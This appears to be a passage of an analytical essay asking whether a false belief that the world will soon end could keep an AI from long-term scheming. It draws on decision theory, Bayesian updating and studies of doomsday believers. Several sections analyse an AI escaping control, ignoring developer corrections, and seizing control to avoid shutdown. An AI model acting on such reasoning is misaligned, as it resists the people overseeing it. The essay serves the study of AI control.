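The same thing happens when the agent considers the lower hazard very unlikely. Suppose it has 99.9% credence that the world has a 50% chance of ending each day, and 0.1% credence that the daily chance is only 0.01%. If the hazard is 50%, the agent can expect one further day. If it is 0.01%, it can expect 9,999. The expected number of further days is therefore

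0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 9,999 ≈ 11

About 10 of these 11 days, or 91%, come from the hypothesis that the agent considers almost certainly false.

Suppose the agent could start a project that will produce 1 unit of utility every day from day 30 onwards. If the agent were certain of the 50% daily hazard, the project would be worth about two billionths of a unit. With 0.1% credence in the lower hazard, the project is worth about 10 units, so the agent would give up several units today to start it, even though it is 99.9% sure of the 50% daily hazard.

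Each day the world survives also changes the agent's beliefs. Surviving a day is twice as likely under the low hazard as under the high one, so the odds in favour of the low hazard roughly double each time.

| Days survived | Credence in the low hazard | Chance that the world ends the next day | Expected further days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 11 |
| 5 | 3% | 48% | 311 |
| 10 | 51% | 25% | 5,059 |
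| 15 | 97% | 1.5% | 9,703 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 9,989 |

After ten days the agent considers the two hypotheses about equally likely, and after twenty it is as sure of the low hazard as it was of the high one at first. An AI that spent its first day mostly on immediate payoffs could be planning years ahead three weeks later, without any change in its values.

### Why the agent keeps to its plans

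A discount rate that falls with delay often goes with changes of mind. Dasgupta and Maskin describe people who decide in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April rather than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but put it off when April comes. A doomsday believer that was inconsistent in this way might never carry out its long-term plans, because it would keep abandoning them for something immediate.

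Halevy shows that doubt about the hazard doesn't have this effect. Suppose the agent with the two hazards can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow. It has only a 50% chance of seeing tomorrow, so the 15 units are worth 7.5 and it takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 units on day 10 and 15 on day 11, the agent prefers to wait for the 15, because a world that reaches day 10 has a 75% chance of reaching day 11.

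When day 10 arrives, the agent still prefers to wait. It now believes it has a 75% chance of seeing the next day, which is what it expected to believe if it got this far. Having survived to day 10, the agent divides its probability that the world reaches each later date by the same number, so the later dates keep their weights relative to one another. Halevy proves that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will keep to its plans, however the hazard changes over time, as long as any impatience in its values is exponential.

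An agent whose values give tomorrow half the weight of today, but day 11 three quarters of the weight of day 10, would make the same choices at first. On day 10, however, it would again give the next day half the weight of the current one, so it would take the 10 units after all. Halevy also notes that uncertainty about the right discount rate, rather than about the hazard, leads to inconsistent choices. Surviving for ten days is evidence about the hazard, but not about how much the agent ought to care about the future.

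Dasgupta and Maskin go further than Halevy and say that survival should make an agent like Sozou's even more determined to wait. But when a single hazard threatens both options, the agent's original plan already allowed for the drop in the expected hazard, so survival doesn't change its preference between two fixed dates. The agent does become more willing to give up something today for something tomorrow. On the first day it would not give up 10 units for 15 a day later, but from day 10 it would.

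### The belief that would work

To make an agent short-sighted about all later dates, developers would have to leave it with no real doubt that a high hazard will last as long as the world does. The value of each period must also not grow fast enough to offset the hazard. Thorstad's formula then applies, and the future is worth only as much as a few periods.

Even a little doubt about a high hazard can give later dates substantial weight again, because the future is expected to be long if the hazard is low. If an agent has credence c in a small constant daily hazard h, and each day has value v, that possibility adds about c × v/h to the value of the future. At h = 0.01% a day, a credence of 0.1% adds about 10 days' worth of value. At h = 0.001%, the same credence adds about 100 days' worth. Being very confident of a high hazard is therefore not enough to make later dates negligible, and the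 lower the hazard the agent considers possible, the less doubt it needs for those dates to matter.

Doubt about how long the danger will last has the same effect. Thorstad discusses the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He finds three arguments for it inconclusive, namely that humanity will become wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. But suppose we give just 1% credence to a risk of 20% this century and 0.01% per century after that, and 99% to a risk of 20% per century forever. The unlikely hypothesis then adds 80 centuries' worth of expected value and the likely one adds about 4.

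The philosopher Richard Chappell has made this argument in general terms, saying that a 1% credence in extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog, quotes the argument and objects that the time of perils is implausible to begin with, and that nobody should give such a claim even a modest probability without substantial evidence. This is a reasonable objection to choosing 1% arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that the right credence is low enough to ignore. For an AI to ignore the possibility of a safer future, its doomsday belief would have to rule that future out much more firmly than "inconclusive" does.

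If an agent believes that the danger is increasing, its expected future can stay short despite some kinds of doubt. Halevy considers a hazard that rises exponentially with age, as human mortality does, for somebody who is unsure how frail they are. In a doomsday version, the agent is sure that the hazard grows by 10% a day but unsure of its starting level, which averages 0.5 across its credences. If those credences again follow an exponential distribution, survival still lowers the hazard the agent expects, but only towards 0.1 a day. By Halevy's formulas, its expected future is about four days long, whereas without the growth it was infinite. This result requires the agent to be certain that the hazard will keep growing. If it gives some credence to a hazard that levels off at a low value, most of its expected future may again come from that possibility.

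If an agent gives zero credence to every daily chance of the world ending below 50%, no evidence can change that, because Bayesian updating never raises a credence of zero. After a thousand ordinary days, the agent will still put the chance of the world ending tomorrow at 50% or more, even though it gave the world at most one chance in 10^301 of lasting that long. Someone who watched a coin land heads a thousand times in a row and still insisted it was fair would be making the same mistake.

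## How certain the agent would have to be

If an agent believes in a single doomsday date, it takes the near-term action only when the survival probability is below s/L. The certainty required therefore depends on how much the agent could gain in a surviving world for each unit it gives up now. To give a sense of scale, the last column of the table describes a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes one prediction a day at that level of confidence.

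| Long-term gain per unit given up (L/s) | Survival probability must be below | Credence in the end must be above | The daily forecaster is wrong once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 100 days |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 2,700 years |
| 1 trillion | 0.000000000001 | 99.9999999999% | 2.7 billion years |

The table has no row for an action that requires no sacrifice, such as keeping a password that might be useful next year. Because the agent gives up nothing, it prefers to keep the password at any survival probability p above zero, however small the expected gain. If p is exactly zero, the agent is indifferent and might still keep the password.

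Developers would not know the ratio in advance, and a capable AI would look for ways to make it larger. Suppose an escape is worth 100 months of work to an AI that thinks the world has a one in a thousand chance of surviving. It won't spend a month on the escape, because the chance of survival would have to be at least one in a hundred. If it finds a way to escape with an hour's work, the ratio rises to about 73,000 and it goes ahead.

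### How easily an extreme credence moves

It is hard for an agent to keep its credence that the world will survive as low as one in a million. Under Bayes' rule, the agent updates on an observation by multiplying its odds of survival by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the observation is if the world continues as if it ends. A survival probability of one in a million means odds of 1 to 999,999. A single observation that is a thousand times as likely if the world continues raises the probability to about one in a thousand, and a second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to about one half.

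Such observations can be ordinary. Suppose the AI finds a message in which one developer asks another whether the asteroid documents are ready. The AI might have a 1 in 100 chance of finding such a message if the developers invented the asteroid, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance if the asteroid is real, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Before reading the message, the AI would not have given up 1 unit now for 500,000 later. After reading it, the AI would give up 1 unit now for anything above about 1,000 later.

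Evidence is often measured in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Going from one in a million to even odds takes about 20 bits, and going from one in a trillion takes about 40. The developer's message supplies about 10. So an AI made a million times more certain of the end would need only about two more messages of this kind to reach even odds.

A false doomsday belief also tends to weaken without any such discovery. Because the world will in fact continue, the AI's observations come from a surviving world. If the AI knows how likely each observation would be in a doomed world and in a surviving one, the expected evidence for survival, in bits, is never negative. It is zero only if the two worlds would look exactly the same. At an average of a tenth of a bit a day, the evidence would offset 20 bits of confidence in doom in 200 days.

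The agent's trust in its source also limits how certain it can be. Suppose it learned about the asteroid entirely from one collection of documents and thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that somebody made them up. If they are made up, the world will almost certainly survive. The agent must then give survival a probability of at least about one in 10,000, however certain the end would be if the documents were genuine. More documents from the same source won't make it much more certain, because whoever forged the first ones could have forged those too.

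### Credence of exactly zero

A survival probability of exactly zero would avoid these problems, since no ordinary evidence can raise it. But statisticians commonly warn against assigning such probabilities. Dennis Lindley named this warning Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for claims that logic alone can settle. Lindley recommended leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the Moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

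Philosophers call a similar principle regularity. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, defines it as the principle that a rational agent gives a claim zero credence only if the claim is impossible given what the agent is certain of. He sets out the main arguments for regularity and rejects them all.

One argument, from David Lewis, is the point about the astronauts, that an agent that gives a claim zero credence and updates by Bayes' rule will stubbornly refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. Easwaran replies that this holds only for evidence to which the agent gave some credence. If the agent gave the evidence zero credence too, it could still come to believe the claim, provided it has a rule for updating on such evidence. If no such evidence could ever appear, it isn't stubborn to go on disbelieving the claim.

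Another argument against giving survival zero credence is that the agent should then be willing to sell, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the world survives. It might lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) proves more generally that whenever an agent's credences can't be made to fit regularity, there is a set of bets that it considers fair but on which it might lose and cannot win.

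Suppose a doomsday believer thinks there is an even chance of rain tomorrow. It must also give even odds to "it will rain tomorrow or the world will survive", because it gives survival zero probability. The agent therefore thinks it fair to buy a £10 bet on rain for £5 and to sell a £10 bet on rain or survival for £5. If it rains, or if it stays dry and the world ends, the agent breaks even. If it stays dry and the world survives, the agent loses £10.

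Easwaran answers that the agent doesn't have to accept a bet whose expected value is exactly zero. It can refuse because it might lose and can't win. More generally, he argues that a credence is only part of an agent's attitude to a claim. An agent may have a credence of zero both in survival and in 2 + 2 = 5, yet consider the first possible and the second impossible.

This reply implies that the doomsday proposal could fail even if the AI's credence in survival were zero. Suppose the AI still considers survival possible and breaks ties as Easwaran suggests. Keeping the password has the same expected utility as deleting it, but only keeping it could turn out to be useful, so the AI keeps it. To remove every reason for long-term planning, developers would have to make the AI treat survival as impossible, which is a stronger condition than giving survival a probability of zero.

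The best-known objections to regularity involve infinitely many possible outcomes. Easwaran describes a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The chance that the dart's exact centre lands on the vertical line down the middle is less than the chance that it lands in a strip around that line, however narrow the strip, so it is smaller than any positive number. Yet the dart has to land somewhere, and the middle line is as possible as any other. Similarly, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, but the probability of this is below 1/2ⁿ for every n.

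Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity by giving such events infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An AI with an infinitesimal credence in survival would never give up an ordinary amount of utility now for an ordinary amount later, but it would still keep the password. Easwaran points out that an infinitesimal credence is nearly as hard to raise as a credence of zero, because only evidence that had an infinitesimal credence can raise it to an ordinary level. Pruss (2021) similarly observes that a prior probability above zero isn't enough to ensure that evidence can confirm a hypothesis.

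The debate is still open. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that every way of assigning probabilities has uncountably many problem cases, in which a genuine possibility gets probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, a vague probability or none at all. On views like Easwaran's, comparisons of confidence can depend on more than the credences themselves. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that such a view is inconsistent with the combination of real-valued credences, a principle about conditional credence and a plausible claim about lotteries over all the whole numbers.

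None of these objections is a good reason to give the world's survival a probability of zero. The world could survive for many ordinary reasons. For example, someone may have miscalculated an orbit, or whoever announced the end may have lied. Survival is therefore unlike one exact point among infinitely many equally likely ones, and the case for Cromwell's rule is strong here even if regularity fails for infinitely thin lines on dartboards. But Cromwell's rule applies to rational agents, and developers might manage to train an AI that breaks it.

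### When the date passes

Suppose the developers succeed, and their AI gives no credence to the world existing on 1 January and is certain that its clock and cameras work. On the morning of 1 January, the cameras show people walking their dogs. To update on this with Bayes' rule, the AI has to divide the joint probability of each hypothesis and the observation by the probability of the observation. Both numbers are zero, so the result is undefined. What the AI does next depends on how its design or training handles such cases.

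Karl Popper's theory of probability avoids dividing by zero. It treats an agent's credence in one claim given another as basic, so the agent can have definite views about what to believe if something with a probability of zero happens. Easwaran considers this one of several workable alternatives to the usual formula. An AI that reasoned this way might already have detailed beliefs about the surviving worlds, and could start planning for them as soon as it saw the dogs.

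A realistic agent is never quite certain of its senses, so Bayes' rule does give an answer, though a strange one. Suppose that before the date, the AI assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to its calendar running ahead, so that it would see an ordinary "1 January" before the real one. It assigns one in a million to somebody feeding it fake video, and one in a billion to a camera fault that produces a convincing image of an ordinary street. When it sees such a street on "1 January", it becomes 99% sure that its calendar is wrong. It then checks the positions of the stars and finds that the calendar is right. Now it is 99.9% sure that somebody is deceiving it, and its credence in survival has stayed at zero throughout.

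If the AI had started with one chance in a billion of survival instead of zero, the same checks would have led it to the truth. Once it had ruled out the calendar and the fake video, survival would be as likely as the camera fault, and it could test the cameras to find out which was true. Because it started at zero, each explanation it rules out only makes it more confident in a worse one.

Armstrong's forum post *JFK was not assassinated* follows an agent of this kind for longer. The agent gives zero probability to President Kennedy having been assassinated. Had it been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the secret service home. After the shooting, it decides that the films are fakes and the body belongs to a twin or an actor. It looks for the conspiracy and never finds it, so it gradually stops expecting anyone to confess. If it investigates thoroughly enough, it starts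 to consider a miracle more likely than a perfect conspiracy. For example, it might conclude that the gunman missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes.

By then, the agent expects nearly the same future as everybody else. It is still wrong about what happened in Dallas, but it predicts that documents and witnesses will keep agreeing with the official story. Armstrong concludes that the zero probability no longer has any practical effect, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to control an agent permanently with a false belief. He adds in the comments that the agent's errors are largest after a moderate amount of investigation, when it believes in extremely efficient government conspiracies but hasn't yet settled on a single miracle.

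The equivalent for a doomsday believer would be to conclude that the world ended in December without any detectable effect. An AI that believed this could still expect its savings to earn interest and its stamps to remain in their albums. If it values those things, it has the same reasons to plan ahead as an AI that never believed in the asteroid. The belief would have kept it short-sighted only until the predicted date and during the confused period afterwards.

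That period could be dangerous. An AI that thinks its calendar is a day fast may wait for the end and remain short-sighted, but one that thinks somebody is faking what it sees has a reason to distrust its developers, ignore their corrections and look for a way to see the real world.

A fixed belief also conflicts with the agent's other beliefs long before the date arrives. If an agent gives no credence to the world existing next year, it must give none to anything that depends on that, including next year's election, the repayment of a mortgage or the training of its own successor. It must also reject any reasoning that leaves a possibility of survival. Suppose the developers fix the AI's belief in the end, but it still thinks that only the asteroid could end the world and that the asteroid has one chance in a thousand of missing. These beliefs are inconsistent, and if the AI plans from the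 asteroid's orbit, it will plan as if survival had a probability of one in a thousand, even if it tells anyone who asks that the end is certain.

Armstrong often wants an agent to act as if something false were true, without believing it. *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist*, another of Armstrong's forum posts, proposes a module that predicts whether an AI will keep the world's stock markets working, and switches the AI off if it won't. A badly motivated AI would keep the markets working to avoid being switched off, so the test works only if the AI acts as though the module had no effect. According to a note at the top of the post, Armstrong would do this by changing what the AI values, leaving its beliefs accurate.

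The discussion of the Kennedy post illustrates the difference with a fair coin. If an agent starts with a credence of two thirds in heads, its credence will move towards one half as it studies the coin. If its designers instead double the value of everything that happens after heads, it will keep acting as if the probability were two thirds, however much it studies the coin.

Developers could use the same method to imitate a doomsday belief, by giving the AI one fixed utility for every world that lasts past December. The AI would then plan as if the end were certain, and no discovery about asteroids would change that. But this changes the AI's values, so the developers would need the control over its goals that the doomsday proposal was meant to make unnecessary. And if the AI could affect whether the world survives, it would have a reason to bring about the end if the fixed utility were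 lower than what it expected in a doomed world.

### The followers of Harold Camping

People have held doomsday beliefs this strong, and economists once measured how such a belief affected a choice about money. Harold Camping, president of the American Christian broadcaster Family Radio, predicted that the saved would rise to Heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everybody else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed the world on 21 October. If he was right, money would be worthless to both groups after 21 May. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 before that date and a larger amount after it (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012).

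The researchers recruited Camping's followers outside a Bible study he led in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on 14 May. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but their church teaches that nobody can know the date. On average, those in the study thought there was about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come within their lifetimes.

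Each participant saw 50 amounts between $1 and $500 and circled those they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew one of the amounts at random. Participants who had circled that amount received a cheque for it that they could not cash for four weeks, and the others received a $5 cheque that they could cash at once. A participant's cutoff is the smallest amount they circled. Participants do best by answering honestly, because their answers affect only whether they receive the drawn amount, not its size.

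The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Family Radio meetings and 29 Adventists. They excluded four of the Family Radio group: a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment, and two people who were only there to observe. All but one of the remaining 23 had a cutoff of at least $500, and the other person's was $200. The Adventists' median cutoff was $7 and their average was about $20.

The Adventists' answers help rule out some other explanations. If people had misunderstood the task or doubted that the researchers would pay, the Adventists should also have demanded large amounts to wait. Instead, their median cutoff implies that they valued $1 in four weeks at about 71 cents today, which is within the range that laboratory studies find.

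Augenblick and colleagues use this figure to estimate what the followers believed. Somebody who is indifferent between $5 now and $500 in four weeks, and is otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, must have a survival probability p for which

5 = (5/7) × p × 500

So p is 1.4%, which means a credence of 98.6% in Camping's prediction. By the same calculation, the follower with a cutoff of $200 put the chance of survival at about 3.5%. The calculation assumes that the value of money is proportional to its amount. The researchers show that if people are risk-averse and have more than $500, the same cutoff implies an even stronger belief in the end.

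The estimate is only an upper limit on the followers' survival probability. A person who gives survival a 1% chance and a person who gives it none would both refuse $500, but a larger offer could separate them. At 1%, a promise of $5,000 in four weeks is worth about $36 today, so the first person should give up $5 for it, while the second would refuse any amount. Refusing $5 million would have implied a survival probability below about 1.4 in a million. Augenblick and colleagues wonder whether true believers would have turned down $5,000, $500,000 or $5 million, but ethics rules kept the researchers from offering sums that might seem coercive.

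The experiment shows that a doomsday belief can make people short-sighted when the long-term gain is about a hundred times the sacrifice, which corresponds to the first row of the table of required credences. It doesn't show that the same people would ignore a gain of a million times the sacrifice, and an AI that hopes to gain lasting influence might think its own choice offers a gain that large.

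Refusing also cost participants fairly little. A participant who circled every amount above $5 would have earned $79 on average if their choice counted. For half of the design, the researchers tossed one coin, so the choice had a 50% chance of counting. For the other half, they tossed four coins, and the choice counted only if all of them landed heads, a chance of about 6%. A participant who refused everything gave up about $37 on average in the first case and less than $5 in the second, assuming the world continued. Some may have been willing to give up that much to avoid betting against their faith, even in private.

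The number of coins shouldn't matter to an agent with fixed beliefs, since it changes the chance of both payments equally. The researchers varied it because they suspected that people partly choose what to believe. In their model, God rewards only complete faith, so a person who already thinks the prophecy fairly likely may do best to adopt a survival probability of exactly zero and accept the financial losses. If those losses become more likely, some people should stop believing. They found no significant difference between the two conditions, but with only 23 followers they could have missed one.

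About half of those approached declined after reading the consent form, and some refused because the experiment seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. The researchers suspect that they lost some of the strictest believers this way. The journal version, *The economics of faith* (2016), reports the same main finding, that the members held extreme and sincere beliefs which did not respond to price. Its abstract is slightly more cautious than the 2012 abstract, which described the result as evidence of a "demand" for such beliefs.

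When 21 May passed, many followers behaved like the agent who blames its calendar. The researchers collected 1,538 posts from an online forum about the prophecy, written in the month before and the month after that date. Two hours after the predicted time, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Over the next few hours, eight other posts endorsed this. When midnight passed too, somebody pointed out that the theory left out daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. New dates followed until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. Like the miracle in Dallas, this explanation fits a world in which everything looks normal.

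Earlier movements had done the same. The Millerites expected Judgment Day in 1843, and many of them then settled on 21 March 1844. Leaders who went on to form the Jehovah's Witnesses later adopted dates in 1874, 1878 and 1881. The other main group to come out of the Millerite movement stopped setting dates and became the Seventh-day Adventists, so the experiment's comparison group also has its origins in a failed doomsday prediction.

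Moving the date can be rational. Suppose a follower gives survival past 21 May a 1% chance: 0.9% for a small error in Camping's timing and 0.1% for the whole prophecy being wrong. On 22 May, they should be 90% sure that the end is still very near. But if the next date also fails, they should lose most of that confidence. Similarly, an AI's doomsday belief can survive one failed date if the AI has another date to fall back on, but not a long series of failed dates if the AI learns properly.

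Arbital's *We can imagine two regimes* discusses a similar case, in which an AI is 99.999% sure that it is living in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors as a result. It treats this as a failure of learning. The hope is that after about a hundred wrong predictions, the AI would generalize and conclude that it isn't in a simulation.

A Bayesian doomsday believer could learn even faster. Suppose developers keep giving it new dates for the end of the world, each with a 99.999% chance of being right if the source is reliable. If the agent initially thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the source is worthless, it will be about 50% sure of this after the first date proves wrong, and almost certain after the second.

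### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Weaker doomsday beliefs are far more common than Camping's. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the chance of a world war in the next ten years was 50% or more. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports these polls and analyses two telephone surveys from 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money and more likely to be spending their savings. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

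Comparisons between countries give a similar result. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries in the early 1980s. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. An earlier study of American saving over time, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), also found a large effect, but Slemrod did not consider the evidence conclusive.

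These are correlations, and fear of war may go with other things that reduce saving. Nineteen countries are too few to separate the possible causes with much confidence. Still, the theory of uncertain lifetimes predicts a correlation in this direction. An even chance of a war within ten years is a hazard of about 7% a year. If the war would kill a person or destroy their savings, and the hazard never fell, money for a retirement thirty years away would have only an eighth of the weight it would have without the hazard. That is a good reason to save less, but most people would still have reason to save something.

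## How much discounting would block the argument

People who save little may be expecting a war, or they may simply care less about their later years than about this one. An AI could also care less about later outcomes, whatever it believes about the end of the world. If b is the discount factor in its values, a long-term stake that is t periods away counts for p × b^t × L. The agent takes the near-term action when this is less than s, which happens when

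b < (s / (pL))^(1/t)

Suppose the long-term action costs 1 unit now and gains a billion units in 100 years. An agent that is certain of survival turns it down only if its yearly discount factor b is below about 0.81. An agent that gives survival one chance in a thousand turns it down only if b is below about 0.87. Being 99.9% sure that the world will end therefore makes little difference to how impatient the agent has to be to reject the action.

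This is because the agent multiplies the stake by p only once, but by b every year. Reducing a billion units to 1 means dividing by ten nine times. The doomsday belief accounts for three of these divisions, so discounting must account for the other six. The table keeps the same stakes and gives the value that b must stay below to block the argument for other delays and beliefs.

| Periods until the payoff | Certain of survival | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
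|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.993 |

Discounting has the least effect on plans that pay off quickly. An agent that discounts the future, like one that expects the world to end soon, will still take long-term actions that require no sacrifice, such as keeping a password.

Steep discounting also makes an agent less useful. Suppose the periods are days, and developers want to block a scheme that would pay off in 100 days. With b at 0.81 a day, the agent gives a result 30 days away about 0.2% of its full weight, so it has almost no interest in a job that takes a month. With a doomsday belief and b at 0.87, the weight is about 1.5%, which is hardly better. (The belief could also remove the month-long job's value altogether, if the predicted date comes before the job is finished.)

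Developers who rely on both discounting and the agent's belief that the world will end soon could lose the benefit of both when the predicted date passes. If the discount factor b is 0.85 per period and the probability of survival p is 0.001, the billion units 100 periods away are worth about 0.09 now, so the agent won't give up 1 unit for them. Once the predicted date has passed, p is close to 1, and a billion units equally far away are worth about 88. The agent will now give up 1 unit for them, although its values haven't changed.

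Sometimes discounting only delays a plan. Suppose b is 0.8 a day, the agent is sure of survival, and the billion units will arrive on a fixed date. With 100 days to go, they are worth about 0.2 units and the agent ignores them. With 92 days to go, they are worth about 1.2, so it makes the sacrifice then, unless the plan had to start earlier.

### When the stake grows

Growth can offset this kind of discounting, as it can offset a hazard. If a payoff grows by a fraction g each period the agent waits, distant payoffs become negligible only if b(1 + g) is below 1. With b at 0.87, this requires growth below about 15% a period.

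Suppose growth is 20%, which makes the factor about 1.04. If an agent gives survival one chance in a thousand, 1 unit invested for more than about 160 periods is worth more to it than 1 unit now, after allowing for p and b. If it gives survival one chance in a million, the threshold is about 320 periods. As long as the agent is not certain of doomsday, a stronger belief in it makes the agent prefer longer investments rather than stop investing.

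If an AI could double its long-term stake every month, blocking the argument would take a b below 0.5 a month. The doubling need not go on forever to matter, since thirty doublings turn 1 unit into about a billion. The argument requires utility to grow, however, and that growth would soon end for an AI whose utility levels off as it gains resources.

### How patient an agent must be to resist shutdown

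*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* also derives a threshold discount factor for its AI, which earns 1 unit of reward per step and faces a 1% risk of shutdown. The AI can end that risk by seizing control, but it then gives up the current step's reward and bears any losses from the fight.

By the paper's formulas, an AI with b = 0.99 seizes control if it would lose less than about 49 units in the fight. If it would lose 10 units, b has to be above about 0.975, and even if it would lose nothing, b has to be above about 0.91. A constant hazard of the world ending would have the same effect as a lower b. The AI with b = 0.99 would have to believe this hazard was more than 8% per step before it passed up a takeover in which it would lose nothing.

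*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that also requires a patient agent. The agent is in a situation unlike any in its training, and can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of those two outcomes means shutdown is no longer best, provided the discount factor b is high enough.

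Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce either version. If the agent has many such states to choose from, it will therefore probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that real systems generalise from what they have learned. An AI that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either, even if it has never come across one.

An impatient agent doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition on b, but it may still avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a result by Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. At any discount rate, shutdown is the least attractive option for most reward functions. The agent doesn't have to fight anyone to stay on, so there is no sacrifice for discounting to magnify. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with a b close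 to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, though *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that they don't argue for this at length.

### Changing utilities instead of probabilities

Developers who want an AI to act as if the end were near could change its utilities and leave its beliefs alone. Armstrong's forum post *Utility vs Probability* (2015) shows that the two methods can have exactly the same effect. Let X be an event that the AI cannot affect. The advantage of one action over another is

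P(X) × (advantage if X happens) + P(not X) × (advantage if X does not happen)

Doubling the odds of X doubles the first term relative to the second. Keeping the odds the same and doubling all the differences in utility between outcomes in which X happens has the same effect.

Suppose an AI thinks the world has an even chance of surviving. A long-term action would leave it 499 units better off if the world survives and 1 unit worse off if it doesn't, so the action has an expected advantage of 249 units. If developers lower the AI's survival probability to 0.001, the advantage becomes about −0.5. They could instead leave the probability at one half and divide all utility differences within the surviving worlds by 999, including differences that arise before the predicted date. The advantage is then about −0.25. The AI declines the action in both cases. The two changes would also lead it to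 make the same choice in every other decision, because the expected advantages under one are always the same positive multiple of those under the other.

A multiplier of zero gives the fixed reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke used to produce "effective disbelief".

A comment on *Utility vs Probability* generalizes the result. When an agent chooses between two actions, each possible world affects the choice only through its probability multiplied by the difference in utility between the actions there. A change in utilities can therefore usually reproduce a change in beliefs, as long as the utility function can distinguish the relevant worlds. The reverse is not always possible, because probabilities can't be negative. For example, developers could make a stamp collector stop working for future stamps by convincing it that the world will end, but no change in the probability of survival could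 make it want to destroy the stamps.

As a result, nobody can tell from an AI's choices alone whether it believes the end is near or cares little about the future. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, another forum post, gives the example of two billionaires who fund research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend. April thinks the research has a 10% chance of success and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn gives it only a 0.001% chance, but thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives because she cares more about the far future. Both expect the equivalent of a billion lives, so they make the same donations. But if they learned the research was certain to succeed, April would value it at 10 billion lives and Autumn at 100 trillion.

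### Are false beliefs less stable?

Armstrong preferred to change an AI's utilities because he thought giving it false beliefs was dangerous, partly because the beliefs might not be stable. In the comments on *Utility vs Probability*, a critic asked for a case where the two methods lead to different behaviour. If there is none, it is unlikely that one method is safe and the other dangerous.

Armstrong first replied that an AI which thinks "I am in an impossible world" seems more dangerous than one which thinks it is in a world it can't improve or worsen. He then admitted that his real reason was that every proposal he had heard for using false beliefs seemed to fail. He later gave a better reason, which was that changing one probability means changing many others to match, while changing the utilities leaves the beliefs consistent. The reply was that developers also have a standard way to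 change a probability and keep the beliefs consistent. They can multiply the probability of every world in which X happens by the same number, exactly as if the AI had seen evidence for X.

In a later post, *Utility, probability and false beliefs*, Armstrong responds to Paul Christiano, who had asked why he used utility changes, by comparing several ways of changing an AI's odds. Applied to an asteroid, they would work as follows:

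- Developers multiply the odds of survival by a fixed number once, and the AI then learns normally. If it finds strong evidence that the asteroid will miss, it comes to expect survival.
- Developers hold the odds of survival at a fixed figure whatever the AI learns. Unless that figure amounts to certainty, the AI no longer maximises expected utility under any consistent set of beliefs, so Armstrong expects this arrangement to be unstable.
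- The AI keeps accurate beliefs about the asteroid's orbit, but gives survival the same odds for every orbit, even one that misses the Earth by a million miles. This is stable until the date arrives, but not afterwards.

If nothing can change the probability of survival, all three methods lead to the same choices. For the one-off change, Armstrong concedes that whether to alter beliefs or utilities is "arguably a matter of taste". He still prefers accurate beliefs, because an AI may need them to learn from experience or improve itself, and they may make it easier to correct.

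In the coin example from the Kennedy discussion, the false belief faded as the AI studied the coin. A change that always doubled the AI's odds of heads, whatever it learned, would last as long as doubling the utilities. So the critic was right about equivalent changes, but a belief that an AI gets from documents is more like the false belief that faded.

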